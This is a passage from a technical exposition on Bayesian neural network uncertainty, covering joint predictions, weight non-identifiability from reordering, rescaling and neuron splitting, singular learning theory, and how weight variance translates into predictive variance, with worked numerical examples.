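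For active learning, the zero-one epistemic measure needed the fewest labels on the image datasets shown. The proposed explanation is that a label is more useful where the networks disagree about the answer than where they differ only in confidence. Mutual information was the best of the three epistemic measures at flagging unfamiliar images, though its AUROC was only about 0.01 higher than that of the squared version. All these results assume that the sampled networks represent the posterior reasonably well.

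### Predictions at several inputs

Every predictive measure so far takes one input at a time, which leaves out whether the predictions at different inputs are likely to be wrong together. The joint predictive distribution for two inputs contains this information:

$$p(y_1, y_2 \mid x_1, x_2, D) = \int p(y_1 \mid x_1, w)\,p(y_2 \mid x_2, w)\,p(w \mid D)\,dw .$$

Both factors depend on the same weights, so the result generally differs from the product of the two separate predictive distributions. In the one-weight model, for example, the outputs at $x_1$ and $x_2$ have covariance $x_1 x_2/(1+n)$, because an error in the weight affects both predictions.

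Two posteriors can agree on every single-input measure of uncertainty but differ in their joint predictions for two inputs. In one posterior, half of the networks give class 1 a probability of 0.99 at both inputs, and the other half give it 0.01 at both. In the other, there are four equal groups of networks, one for each combination of 0.99 and 0.01 across the two inputs. At either input alone, half of the networks in each posterior give 0.99 and half give 0.01, so both posteriors have 1 bit of predictive entropy, 0.08 bits of expected entropy and 0.92 bits of mutual information. But the entropy of the pair of labels is 1.14 bits in the first posterior and 2 bits in the second.

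The difference matters for active learning. In the first posterior, learning that $y_1$ is class 1 raises the probability of class 1 at the second input from 0.5 to 0.98, so a second label adds very little information. In the second posterior, that probability stays at 0.5. The two labels together provide 0.98 bits of information about the weights in the first posterior and 1.84 bits in the second. Adding up the single-input values gives 1.84 bits for both posteriors.

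It also matters for risk. If someone accepts class 1 at both inputs, the expected number of errors is one under either posterior, but the probability that both answers are wrong is 0.49 under the first and 0.25 under the second. Ian Osband and colleagues have argued for judging uncertainty methods by joint predictions over several inputs, because a method can do well on each input separately and still get the dependencies between its predictions wrong.

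## Different weights that compute the same function

Sampled networks with very different weights can give the same prediction at an input. Some compute the same function, so their predictions match at every input. This is called non-identifiability. Such weight settings fit any dataset equally well, so the posterior stays spread over all of them, however certain the predictions become.

### Two weights and one product

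The smallest example replaces the weight in $y = wx + \varepsilon$ with a product of two weights:

$$y = abx + \varepsilon .$$

This network has one hidden unit and no ReLU. The weight $a$ leads into the unit and $b$ leads out of it. As before, each weight has the prior $N(0,1)$, the noise has variance 1, and all $n$ observations lie at $x = 1$. Suppose the true product $ab$ is 2. The data then determine $ab$ with a variance of about $1/n$, but the weight pairs $(1, 2)$, $(4, \tfrac12)$ and $(-1, -2)$ all fit the data equally well. As $n$ grows, the posterior concentrates on the curve $b = 2/a$, which has one branch where both weights are positive and another where both are negative.

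Only the prior limits how far the posterior spreads along this curve. Rewriting the prior in terms of $a$ and the product $ab$ introduces a factor of $1/|a|$, so in the limit

$$p(a \mid ab = 2) \;\propto\; \frac{1}{|a|}\exp\!\left[-\tfrac12\left(a^2 + \frac{4}{a^2}\right)\right].$$

The mean of $a$ is 0, because $a$ and $-a$ are equally probable. Its variance, by numerical integration, is 2.46.

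| Data | Variance of $a$ | Variance of $ab$ | Predictive variance at $x^* = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 101 |
| 999 observations with mean 2 | 2.46 | 0.001 | 1.1 |
| Unlimited | 2.46 | 0 | 1 |

The predictive variances are the same as in the one-weight model with 0 and 999 observations. But the variance of each weight has more than doubled, because a product of 2 requires larger weights than the prior typically gives. Most of this variance comes from the distance between the two branches. On the positive branch alone, the variance of $a$ is 0.24.

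The covariance matrix of the weights is not enough to establish that the function is certain. The correlation between $a$ and $b$ is 0.81, so they tend to move together, but this does not imply that their product is constant. A Gaussian with the same means and covariances would give $ab$ a variance of about 10.

*On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (Kobialka, Kolb and colleagues, 2026) studies this model with any number $M$ of hidden units, which computes the function $x\sum_m a_m b_m$. With one unit and a fairly weak prior, a plot of the posterior looks like a butterfly, with a wing on each branch. Its peaks are at $a = b = \sqrt2$ and $a = b = -\sqrt2$, because a Gaussian prior has its highest density where $a^2 + b^2$ is smallest. As $M$ grows, the variance of each weight approaches its prior variance, and the covariance between a unit's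 two weights shrinks to $2/M$. In the example, the variance of each weight is 2.46 with one unit, 1.5 with two and 0.95 with ten. With ten units, the data can therefore determine the function completely while leaving each weight about as uncertain as it was under the prior. This helps explain why Izmailov and colleagues found that the prior tends to set the scale of the posterior in large networks.

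### Reordering and rescaling neurons

Networks with ReLU units have similar redundancies. A network with one hidden layer of $M$ units, or neurons, computes

$$f(x) = \sum_{m=1}^{M} v_m\,\phi(u_m^\top x), \qquad \phi(z) = \max(z, 0),$$

where $u_m$ holds the incoming weights of neuron $m$ and $v_m$ is its outgoing weight.

Two neurons in the same hidden layer can exchange all their weights without changing the function, because the order of the terms in a sum does not matter. Five neurons have 120 orders and ten have about 3.6 million. If the prior treats all neurons alike, the posterior contains an equal copy of every solution for each order. *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (2023) shows this with 10,000 checkpoints of networks with two hidden neurons. In the plot of their output weights, the main peak appears twice, once for each order.

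A network with one input and two neurons, the first with $u = 1$ and $v = 1$ and the second with $u = -2$ and $v = 2$, computes $x$ for positive inputs and $-4x$ for negative ones. Suppose half the posterior probability is on this order of the neurons and half on the reverse. The incoming weight in the first position is 1 or $-2$, with a variance of 2.25, and the outgoing weight is 1 or 2, with a variance of 0.25. The second position has the same variances, so the trace of the weight covariance is 5. The variance of the function is zero at every input because both orders compute the same function.

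The same example shows why Bayesian model averaging averages predictions instead of weights. The average weights are $u = -0.5$ and $v = 1.5$ in both positions. A network with these weights predicts 0 at $x = 1$, where every network in the posterior predicts 1.

The second redundancy is rescaling. For any positive $c$, $\phi(cz) = c\,\phi(z)$, so multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by $c$ and dividing its outgoing weight by $c$ leaves the function unchanged. But it multiplies the variances of the incoming weights by $c^2$ and divides the variance of the outgoing weight by $c^2$. Suppose a neuron with one input has a posterior variance of 0.01 for each of its two weights. Rescaling every sampled network with $c = 10$ changes these variances to 1 and 0.0001. Their sum rises about fiftyfold, from 0.02 to 1.0001, although each sampled network still computes the same function.

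The rescaled distribution is also a correct posterior if the prior is rescaled in the same way, so the raw spread of the weights has no absolute meaning. Two researchers could start from the same beliefs about functions, see the same data and make the same predictions, but report weight variances that differ by a factor of fifty.

Rescaling also changes the posterior entropy. For a neuron with five inputs and one output, $c = 10$ multiplies the five incoming weights by 10 and divides the outgoing weight by 10, which adds $4\log_2 10$, or 13.3 bits, to the entropy.

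A standard Gaussian prior favours some scalings over others. Kobialka and colleagues show that the squared size of the weights is smallest when a neuron's incoming and outgoing weight vectors have equal length, so the MAP solution is balanced in this way. The posterior still spreads around the balanced point, as it did along each branch of the curve $ab = 2$.

### When the function is certain and the weights are not

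Rügamer (2026), in *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks*, states the general result. Put all weight settings that compute the same function into one class. Suppose that, as data accumulate, the posterior concentrates on a single class, whose function is $f^*$. Then, at any fixed input $x$,

$$\mathrm{Var}_{w \mid D}\bigl[f_w(x)\bigr] \to 0,$$

while the covariance of the weights can remain positive or even grow without limit. The reason is simple: in the limit, every sampled network computes $f^*$, so their predictions cannot differ.

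Reordering and rescaling preserve the network's function on every input, including those far from the training data. The weight variance they produce therefore adds no predictive uncertainty, even on a corrupted image or an image of an unknown class. If a posterior varied only in these ways, the Bayesian network would have the same confidence and accuracy as a single network with the same function.

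The result assumes that the data determine a single function. Observations at $x = 1$ did so in the $a \cdot b$ example, but a flexible network can fit the training data with many functions that differ at other inputs, where the variance may not vanish.

For a ReLU network of exactly the right width, Rügamer gives the limiting posterior as an equal mixture of the $M!$ orders of one weight setting $w^*$:

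$$p(w \mid D) = \frac{1}{M!}\sum_{\pi} \delta_{\pi w^*} ,$$

where $\pi$ runs over the orders and $\delta$ puts all the probability on a single point. The trace of the weight covariance is then the sum of the squared distances of the neurons' weight vectors from their average. It measures how different the neurons are from one another, as in the two-neuron example.

The mixture leaves out rescaling because $w^*$ has the smallest norm of the weight settings that compute $f^*$. Leaving it out is correct for the minimisers of a loss with weight decay, but with a Gaussian prior of fixed variance, the posterior keeps some spread along the rescalings even with unlimited data. In the $a \cdot b$ example, the two balanced points alone would give each weight a variance of 2, while the full posterior gives 2.46.

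Rügamer proposes to count the remaining weight variance as epistemic uncertainty. Neither mutual information nor the variance of the predictions includes it. This variance does reflect a lack of knowledge about the weights, but no further data could reduce it and no prediction depends on it, so it is of little use for deciding whether to trust an answer or collect more labels.

### One neuron shared among several

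Networks with more neurons than they need have a further redundancy. Suppose that the true function has a neuron with weights $(u^*, v^*)$. A wider network can replace it with $k$ copies, where copy $m$ has weights

$$u_m = \sqrt{c_m}\,u^*, \qquad v_m = \sqrt{c_m}\,v^*, \qquad c_m \ge 0, \quad \sum_{m=1}^{k} c_m = 1 .$$

Copy $m$ contributes a fraction $\sqrt{c_m} \cdot \sqrt{c_m} = c_m$ of the original neuron's output, so the copies together reproduce it. The sum of the squared weights also stays the same, because the squared weights of copy $m$ sum to $c_m$ times those of the original. Splitting a neuron therefore changes neither the likelihood nor the density of a Gaussian prior. Because the shares $c_m$ can vary continuously, splitting gives a continuous set of weights that compute the same function, whereas reordering the neurons gives separate points.

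Since the posterior density is the same for all shares, their distribution depends on how much volume of weight space lies near each combination. A neuron with $p$ inputs has $p + 1$ weights. In that many dimensions, the volume at distance $r$ from the origin grows as $r^p$, so each copy contributes a factor of $r_m^p$, where $r_m = \sqrt{c_m}$. Changing variables from $r_m$ to $c_m$ gives

$$p(c_1, \dots, c_k) \;\propto\; \prod_{m=1}^{k} c_m^{\alpha - 1}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{p+1}{2} .$$

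This is a symmetric Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution for positive shares that add up to one. Kobialka and colleagues derived the result, and Rügamer used it to calculate the means and variances of the weights. The mean share is $1/k$ and the variance of a share is

$$\mathrm{Var}[c_m] = \frac{k-1}{k^2(k\alpha + 1)} .$$

For five inputs and two copies, $\alpha = 3$. The mean share is $\tfrac12$ and the variance is $1/(4 \times 7) = 1/28$, which gives a standard deviation of 0.19. About 90% of the time, a copy's share lies between 0.19 and 0.81. The weights are proportional to $\sqrt{c_m}$, which has a mean of 0.69 and a standard deviation of 0.14. If one of the original neuron's weights is 2, the corresponding weight in each copy is about 1.39 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.28, and unlimited data would not reduce this spread.

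Adding more copies of a neuron makes each one smaller, so the variance of each individual weight falls, but the total variance across the copies rises. This total is about 4% of the original neuron's squared size with two copies, 7% with eight, and 8% in the limit of many copies. These percentages include only the variance from how the neuron is split into shares, not the much larger variance from reordering.

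Rügamer proves the theory for networks with one hidden layer, and it does not describe the further redundancies in deeper networks. Another limit is that the Dirichlet distribution depends on the Gaussian prior.

The calculation is also limited because it fixes in advance which original each neuron copies. If a network with six neurons represents a function that needs five, there are 1,800 ways to make this assignment. Each has its own continuous set of equivalent weights, and two sets meet only where some share is zero. The result describes the spread within one set but not how the posterior divides its probability among the sets.

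Finally, the derivation uses a tube of uniform width around each set, but the width of a real posterior can vary. In the $a \cdot b$ example, the band of weights that fit the data well is narrower where one of the weights is large. The Dirichlet distribution is therefore best treated as an approximation that needs to be tested experimentally.

### Simulations with a known network

Rügamer tested the theory on data simulated from a network with five inputs and five hidden neurons, with Gaussian noise added. The fitted networks had 5, 10, 20 or 40 hidden neurons, up to eight times as many as necessary, and the training sets ranged from 64 to 16,384 data points. Each run trained a network in the ordinary way, then started a chain, a sequence of samples from the posterior, from the trained weights. The main sampler was the No-U-Turn Sampler, a version of HMC that sets the length of its paths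 automatically.

In networks of the correct width, the average prediction approached the true function as the data increased, while the trace of the weight covariance, computed over all orders of the neurons, stayed constant. Within a single order, the weight variance vanished. The remaining variance was therefore almost entirely due to reordering. (The calculation for $a \cdot b$ suggests that a little should also remain from rescaling, about a quarter of the prior variance in that example and less per weight in neurons with more inputs.)

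In the wider networks, the copies' shares closely followed the Dirichlet prediction for groups of 2 to 14 copies. The means and variances of the weights also matched the theory. This is good evidence that the approximation works for this kind of network, though the true function always came from the same family as the fitted networks.

Extra width made little difference to the predictions once there was enough data. With 2,048 data points, the sampled networks had a test error between 0.201 and 0.204 at all four widths. With only 64, the error rose from 0.220 at the correct width to 0.299 at 40 neurons, so extra width made predictions worse in small samples even though different weights can compute the same function.

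The chains almost never changed the order of their neurons, with fewer than one expected change per chain in every setting. Rügamer also proves that a sampler that moves in sufficiently small, smooth steps will almost surely stay in the order where it started. The measured weight variance therefore depends on the number of chains, because a single chain misses the variance due to reordering, while several chains with different starting points capture some of it. Reordering does not affect the predictions.

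This redundancy can cause problems for methods that use weight variances directly. One simulation used active learning with 40 neurons and between 64 and 16,384 labels. The weight uncertainty stayed almost constant, while a measure of uncertainty in the function fell below the chosen threshold at round 5. If the stopping rule had required weight uncertainty to fall, labeling would have continued.

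Another simulation used elastic weight consolidation, which trains a network on a second task while penalising changes to weights that seem important for the first. The network had 20 neurons for a function that needs five. The standard method overestimated the importance of groups of equivalent neurons about sevenfold, and so restricted learning too much. Removing the part of the importance estimate due to redundancy reduced the error on the second task by about 0.125.

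### Why redundant weights need not harm prediction

Extra weights don't necessarily make predictions worse. In a singular model, the error of Bayesian averaging is $\lambda/n$ rather than the $d/2n$ of a regular model. Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory explains where $\lambda$ comes from and why it is usually smaller than $d/2$.

Let $K(w)$ be the KL divergence from the truth to the predictions of the network with weights $w$, averaged over the training distribution. Apart from possible logarithmic factors, the prior probability that $K(w)$ is below a small number $\epsilon$ shrinks in proportion to $\epsilon^\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is a constant called the real log canonical threshold. When $\lambda$ is small, weights with $K(w)$ below $\epsilon$ remain relatively common as $\epsilon$ decreases.

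In a regular model, $K(w)$ grows as the squared distance from a single best setting. The settings with $K(w) < \epsilon$ form a $d$-dimensional ellipsoid whose width is proportional to $\sqrt\epsilon$. Its volume is proportional to $\epsilon^{d/2}$, so $\lambda = d/2$, or 1 for two weights. In the $a \cdot b$ example, $K(w) = (ab - 2)^2/2$ at $x = 1$, and the settings with $K(w) < \epsilon$ form a band along the curve $ab = 2$. The band's width shrinks with $\sqrt\epsilon$ while its length stays about the same, so its volume is proportional to $\epsilon^{1/2}$ and $\lambda = \tfrac12$. *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework* (Watanabe, 2024) gives a formula for $\lambda$ that yields the same value.

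The error follows from the evidence, the average likelihood under the prior:

1. Relative to the true distribution, a weight setting loses a factor of about $e^{-nK(w)}$ in likelihood over $n$ examples. Settings with $K(w)$ well above $1/n$ therefore contribute almost nothing.
2. The evidence is then roughly proportional to the prior probability that $K(w) < 1/n$, which is $n^{-\lambda}$. Its negative natural logarithm is $\lambda \log n$, plus the part due to noise in the data.
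3. The evidence for $n+1$ examples divided by the evidence for $n$ is the posterior predictive probability of the next example. The expected excess loss on that example is therefore $\lambda\log(n+1) - \lambda\log n$, or about $\lambda/n$.

To leading order, the $a \cdot b$ model thus has an expected error of $1/(2n)$, the same as the one-weight model and half that of a regular model with two weights.

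According to Watanabe, for $\lambda$ to be below $d/2$, the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives of the expected loss) must be singular at some best weight setting, and the prior density there must be positive. Jeffreys' prior, a standard choice of prior that does not depend on the coordinates, fails the second condition because its density is zero at singular points, and it gives a $\lambda$ of at least $d/2$. The advantage therefore depends on both the model and the prior. If no weight setting reproduces the truth, the error also includes the smallest $K$ that the model can reach, which more data will not remove.

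The formula applies to very large samples. *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) notes that the theory is asymptotic and often requires technical conditions that one has to check after transforming the weights. Watanabe observes that even a huge dataset is far from infinite for a deep network.

Before that limit, the weight posterior can jump from one part of weight space to another as data accumulate, instead of narrowing steadily around one point. Watanabe divides weight space into regions and shows that the probability of region $k$ is roughly proportional to $e^{-nL_k}\,n^{-\lambda_k}$, where $L_k$ is the lowest expected loss in the region. If one region has $\lambda = 1$ and a loss 0.01 higher than another region with $\lambda = 10$, the first is more probable until about 8,100 examples, despite its worse fit, because good settings are more common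 there. After that, the second region is more probable.

### How sampling chains differ in weights and predictions

Izmailov and colleagues looked for a similar difference between weights and predictions in much larger networks. They ran three HMC chains from different random starting points and compared them using R-hat, a standard diagnostic that is roughly the variance of all the samples together divided by the average variance within each chain. A value near 1 means the chains cover the same range, while a large value means they have stayed in different places.

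The $a \cdot b$ example shows how R-hat can differ between weights and predictions. If one chain explores the positive branch and another the negative branch, the variance of $a$ is 0.24 within each chain and 2.46 overall, so its R-hat is about 10. The R-hat of $ab$ is 1 because both branches give the same product.

Izmailov and colleagues computed R-hat for both the weights and the predicted class probabilities on test data. About 91% of the predicted probabilities had an R-hat below 1.1 on CIFAR-10, as did 98% on IMDB, a set of film reviews that the network classifies as positive or negative. Most weights also had a small R-hat, but some had a very large one. The chains therefore sampled from different distributions over the weights but produced similar distributions over most predictions.

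Redundancy is a natural explanation, but these diagnostics do not prove it. The image network used the smooth activation function Swish instead of ReLU, so exact ReLU rescaling does not apply, although its units can still exchange places. Large R-hat values could also mean that the chains had reached regions with different functions, and about 9% of the predictive probabilities on CIFAR-10 had R-hat values above the 1.1 threshold. Izmailov and colleagues caution that no diagnostic can guarantee that a sampler has found all the important parts of a posterior.

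The chains did not compute exactly the same averaged function. On clean CIFAR-10 images, one chain chose the same class as the other two combined 94% of the time. On the corrupted images of CIFAR-10-C, agreement fell to 86%. The average total variation distance between their predictive distributions, which can range from 0 to 1, rose from 0.074 to 0.133. Some of the disagreement is due to the limited number of samples, which matters more on images where the leading classes have similar probabilities. But reordering alone would add no disagreement on either set of images.

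Even within one chain, the sampled networks made diverse predictions. Izmailov and colleagues found that, for some test images, the predicted probability of the correct class alternated between near 1 and near 0 along the chain. The spread of this posterior therefore includes differences in the functions the networks compute, as well as any redundancy in the weights.

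## How much weight variation changes the prediction

Reordering and rescaling neurons leaves a network's function unchanged. Most other weight changes alter the function, but by very different amounts. Changing one weight by 0.1 may change the output a lot, while the same change to another weight has almost no effect, and both effects depend on the input. Predictive variance therefore depends on both how uncertain the weights are and how sensitive the output is to each weight at a particular input.

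### The first-order formula

Suppose that a network has a single output $f(x, w)$, and let $\bar w$ be the posterior mean of the weights. For weights close to $\bar w$, the output is approximately linear in $w$:

$$f(x, w) \approx f(x, \bar w) + J(x)\,(w - \bar w), \qquad J(x) = \left[\frac{\partial f}{\partial w_1}, \dots, \frac{\partial f}{\partial w_d}\right]_{w = \bar w}.$$

The row vector $J(x)$, known as the Jacobian, holds the sensitivity of the output to each weight. The term $f(x, \bar w)$ is the same for every sampled network, so all the variance comes from the other term. Squaring that term and averaging over the posterior gives

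$$\mathrm{Var}_{w \mid D}[f(x, w)] \approx J(x)\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[(w - \bar w)(w - \bar w)^\top\bigr]\,J(x)^\top = J(x)\,\Sigma\,J(x)^\top ,$$

where $\Sigma$ is the weight covariance. This is the epistemic part of the predictive variance, and any noise in the outcome adds to it. If the weights are independent, it reduces to $\sum_j J_j^2 \sigma_j^2$, where $\sigma_j^2$ is the variance of weight $j$. In the one-weight model, $J = x^*$ and $\Sigma = 1/(1+n)$, so the formula gives the earlier result of $x^{*2}/(1+n)$.

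The formula is exact when the output is linear in the weights. In *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Model Construction*, Wilson (2020) shows that if the output is $w^\top\phi(x)$, where $\phi(x)$ is a vector of fixed features of the input, then the outputs at inputs $x$ and $x'$ have covariance $\phi(x)^\top \Sigma\, \phi(x')$. When $x' = x$, this is the variance of the output. The output layer of a neural network has the form $w^\top\phi(x)$ if we treat the earlier layers as fixed.

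For example, an output layer might have two independent weights with variances 4 and 0.01. For an input with features $(0.1, 3)$, the variance of the weighted sum is $0.1^2 \times 4 + 3^2 \times 0.01 = 0.13$. For an input with features $(3, 0.1)$, it is about 36. The weight posterior and the length of the feature vector are the same in both cases.

| Weight variances | Sum | Variance at features (0.1, 3) | Variance at features (3, 0.1) |
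|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 0.01 | 4.01 | 0.13 | 36.00 |
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 9.01 | 9.01 |

Changing both weight variances to 1 halves their sum but raises the predictive variance at the first input about 70-fold. A narrower posterior, as measured by the trace, can therefore make a prediction much less certain.

Correlations between weights also affect how much the prediction varies. If two weights each have variance 1 and their correlation is $-0.99$, their weighted sum has variance 0.02 for features $(1, 1)$, because the errors in the two weights almost cancel. For features $(1, -1)$ the errors add up, and the variance is 3.98.

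For networks that are not linear in their weights, the formula is reliable only when the posterior is narrow enough for the linear approximation to hold. In the $a \cdot b$ example, with unlimited data and only the positive branch, each weight has a mean of 1.49 and a variance of 0.24, and their covariance is $-0.22$. At $x = 1$, the true variance of the product is 0, but the formula gives 0.09, and omitting the covariance would give 1.06. Before any data, both weights have a mean of 0, so the sensitivities at the mean are also 0 and the formula gives a variance of 0, although the true variance is 1.

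### Broader weights and more certain predictions

The table's two posteriors were invented, but Choi and colleagues found a similar divergence in trained networks. Weight uncertainty rose and predictive uncertainty fell as the training set grew.

They used graph neural networks, which represent a molecule as atoms joined by bonds, to predict chemical properties. Five layers of ordinary weights turn each molecule into a vector $z$ of 64 features, and a Bayesian output layer computes $y = z^\top w + b$. The output weights have independent Gaussian posteriors, fitted with Bayes by Backprop, and a prior of $N(0, 1)$. The bias $b$ adds almost nothing to the uncertainty, so

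$$\mathrm{Var}[y \mid z, D] \approx \sum_{i=1}^{64} z_i^2\,\sigma_i^2 .$$

The main dataset has about 14,000 measurements of the partition coefficient, which describes how a compound divides between octanol and water. Averaged over 30 training runs, the mean standard deviation of the output weights rose from 0.05 with 1% of the training data to 0.11 with 20%, while prediction error and predictive uncertainty both fell. The trends were the same on five other datasets, which cover boiling point, melting point, vapour pressure, enthalpy and Gibbs free energy.

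Choi and colleagues attribute this to what they call latent-posterior alignment. As data accumulate, the network makes the features $z_i$ larger where the corresponding weight has a small variance and smaller where the variance is large. They measure this with the score

$$1 - \frac{\sum_i |z_i|\,\sigma_i}{\sum_i |z_i| \,\sum_i \sigma_i} .$$

In the example with weight variances of 4 and 0.01, the score is 0.92 for features $(0.1, 3)$ and 0.08 for features $(3, 0.1)$. Even with 64 equal features and 64 equal standard deviations, the score is 0.98. A high score alone is therefore not evidence of alignment, but a rise in the score can be. The score rose with the amount of data on all six datasets.

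Alignment affects the average level of uncertainty, while feature size explains some of the differences between molecules. The 5% of test molecules with the highest predictive uncertainty had larger features than the rest, but about the same alignment pattern. Tripling every feature multiplies the variance by nine.

### Tests of the alignment account

To test whether alignment causes the fall in uncertainty, Choi and colleagues tried to prevent alignment. They trained networks with one of three penalties: an L1 penalty on the features, which pushes many of them to zero; an L2 penalty on the features, which shrinks them more evenly; or a penalty on alignment itself. In all three cases, the alignment score fell, and the predictive uncertainty and error rose.

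The direct penalty is weaker evidence than it may seem. It rewards large products $|z_i|\sigma_i$ relative to the sizes of the features and standard deviations, and the squares of those products add up to the predictive variance, so some increase in uncertainty follows almost automatically. The L1 and L2 results are more surprising, because smaller features would reduce the variance if nothing else changed. However, Choi and colleagues acknowledge that these penalties also change the features' size, sparsity and capacity to carry information. They conclude that alignment contributes to predictive uncertainty, but do not claim it is the only cause.

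Two further tests changed the weight posterior more directly. The training objective is the expected prediction loss plus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the prior, so lowering $\beta$ weakens the prior's influence. Doing so made the weight posteriors narrower, especially with more data, but hardly changed the error or the predictive uncertainty. Narrowing the prior also made the posteriors narrower, but the error and the predictive uncertainty both rose. If the average spread of the weights determined predictive uncertainty, it would be expected to fall in both tests.

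Choi and colleagues also trained networks with a reward for alignment. Predictive uncertainty fell substantially, while the average weight uncertainty and the error hardly changed. Uncertainty also became more closely related to the scarcity of training data in feature space. Calibration stayed about the same on the main dataset but worsened slightly on some others. Lower uncertainty with the same error is an improvement only if the network was underconfident beforehand. These tests did not include a shift in the distribution of molecules.

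### A simpler explanation of the broadening

The weights might become more uncertain simply because the network has stopped using some features. The KL term in the objective pulls every weight towards the prior, and only the prediction loss opposes it. Once a feature is unused, the variance of its weight no longer affects the prediction loss, so that variance returns to its prior value of 1.

A short calculation makes this precise. Assume that the features are fixed and the noise is Gaussian with variance $s^2$, and let $m_i$ be the average of $z_i^2$ over the $n$ training examples. The variance of weight $i$ adds $n m_i \sigma_i^2 / 2s^2$ to the expected loss, and its part of the KL term is $\tfrac{\beta}{2}(\sigma_i^2 - \ln \sigma_i^2)$ plus terms that do not depend on $\sigma_i$. Minimising the sum gives

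$$\sigma_i^2 = \frac{1}{1 + n m_i / \beta s^2} .$$

An unused feature has $m_i = 0$ and a weight variance of 1. The objective gives large, heavily used features low-variance weights, even when the features cannot adapt. Averaged over the training inputs, each weight adds $m_i\sigma_i^2$ to the predictive variance. Under the formula, this contribution is always below $\beta s^2/n$, however broad the weight's posterior is.

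Here is an example with two features and $\beta = s^2 = 1$, in which the network almost stops using one feature as the amount of data increases.

| Examples | Mean squared features | Weight standard deviations | Their average | Epistemic variance of the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 and 1 | 0.10 and 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.020 |
| 1,000 | 1 and 0.001 | 0.03 and 0.71 | 0.37 | 0.0015 |

The average weight uncertainty nearly quadruples while the epistemic variance falls by more than 90%. The weight that matters to the output has become more certain, as classical theory would predict, but the average doesn't show this.

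Several of Choi and colleagues' results fit this explanation. The KL divergence from the prior fell as the data increased, and the means of the weights stayed near zero, so the fall came mainly from the variances moving towards 1. The average standard deviation of 0.11 is still far from 1, but a few unused weights would be enough to produce it. If 60 of the 64 weights kept a standard deviation of 0.05 and the other four returned to the prior, the average would be 0.11.

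The calculation with fixed features predicts that lowering $\beta$ should reduce predictive uncertainty roughly in proportion, which did not happen. The features may have grown as the weight variances shrank, offsetting the reduction. That would support the view of Choi and colleagues that the features and the posterior adapt together, although they leave open why the posterior broadens. On the simpler reading, much of the alignment follows from the objective, without a separate strategy for reducing uncertainty.

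The result also applies to a narrow kind of Bayesian network, in which only the output layer has a posterior, so the analysis ignores uncertainty in the weights of the five earlier layers. Those layers learn different features from 1% and 20% of the data, so the two averages describe weights attached to different features. Choi and colleagues therefore do not regard the broadening as a violation of the Bernstein-von Mises theorem, which concerns the exact posterior of a model specified in advance. They do not know whether alignment would appear in fully Bayesian networks or with other approximations.

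*Wide Bayesian neural networks have a simple weight posterior* (Hron, Novak and colleagues, 2022) gives a related theoretical result for fully Bayesian networks. Under a change of coordinates that depends on the data, the posterior over the weights approaches the prior as the layers widen. In these coordinates, the weights of a very wide network look almost as uncertain after training as before. The change of coordinates contains the information from the data and determines which functions the weights compute.

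### Saturation in classifiers

In a classifier, there is another step between the weights and the prediction, because the network converts its logits to probabilities. With two classes and a single logit $a$, the probability of class 1 is $p = 1/(1 + e^{-a})$. Its slope is $p(1-p)$, so for small variations the first-order formula becomes

$$\mathrm{Var}[p] \approx \bigl[p(1-p)\bigr]^2\, J(x)\,\Sigma\,J(x)^\top ,$$

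where $J(x)$ is now the sensitivity of the logit. The slope is 0.25 at a logit of 0, 0.0066 at 5 and 0.0000003 at 15. At large logits the probability is saturated, meaning that even a considerable change in the logit barely moves it.

Suppose that half the sampled networks give a logit of 5 and the other half a logit of 15. The logits differ threefold, but the probabilities are 0.993 and 0.9999997. The predictive entropy is 0.032 bits, the expected entropy is 0.029 bits, and the mutual information is about 0.003 bits. If the logits are instead $-5$ and 5, their variance is still 25, but the two halves predict different classes and the mutual information is 0.94 bits.

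The shape of the logit distribution also matters. Fisher and Marzouk (2025), in *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Make Confident Predictions?*, use a standard approximation for Gaussian logits. If the logit has mean $\mu$ and variance $v$, the averaged probability is roughly

$$p(y^* = 1 \mid x^*, D) \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sqrt{8/\pi + v}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For a mean of 10 and a variance of 25, this gives 0.97. The networks with logits of 5 and 15 have the same mean and variance but an averaged probability of 0.997. The difference is due to the Gaussian's tail, since about 2% of its logits are below zero.

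With a mean logit of 2, increasing the logit variance from 0 to 25 lowers the averaged probability from about 0.9 to 0.65. The added variance moves the prediction towards 0.5, but in this approximation it never changes which class is more probable, because the sign of $\mu$ stays the same. Weight uncertainty can therefore reduce a classifier's confidence without changing any of the classes it predicts.

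In a classifier with one logit for each class, weight variation also leaves the probabilities unchanged if it adds the same number to every logit. For example, logits of $(5, 0, 0)$ and $(15, 10, 10)$ give identical predictions. The variance of each logit can therefore be large even when the probabilities do not vary.

### Equally good fits with different predictions

Weight variation can also change predictions a lot while hardly changing the fit to the training data. *The Case for Bayesian Deep Learning* (Wilson, 2020) describes large valleys in the loss landscape, along which the training loss stays low but the networks make meaningfully different predictions on test data. Bayesian averaging differs most from using a single network in this case.

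Fisher and Marzouk constructed a network in which they could calculate this effect exactly. They gave the output weights a continuous Gaussian prior but restricted the inner weights to a finite list of candidates, $\Theta_1, \dots, \Theta_J$. For any one candidate, the hidden features are fixed and the output is linear in the remaining weights, so the prediction is Gaussian. The full posterior predictive distribution is then a weighted mixture of Gaussians:

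$$p(y^* \mid x^*, D) = \sum_{j=1}^{J} \pi_j\, N\bigl(y^*;\, \mu_j(x^*),\, s_j^2(x^*)\bigr), \qquad \pi_j = \frac{\rho_j L_j}{\sum_k \rho_k L_k} .$$

Here $\rho_j$ is the prior probability of candidate $j$, and $L_j$ is its evidence, the probability of the training outputs averaged over the output weights.

The predictive variance of the mixture is

$$\sum_j \pi_j\, s_j^2(x^*) + \sum_j \pi_j\,\bigl(\mu_j(x^*) - \bar\mu(x^*)\bigr)^2 ,$$

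where $\bar\mu$ is the weighted average of the means. Each $s_j^2$ consists of the noise variance plus an exact $J\Sigma J^\top$ term for the output weights. The second sum is the disagreement between candidates, which a linear approximation around any single candidate leaves out. If two equally probable candidates predict 1 and 3, each with a variance of 0.04, the full variance is 1.04, or 26 times what either candidate gives alone.

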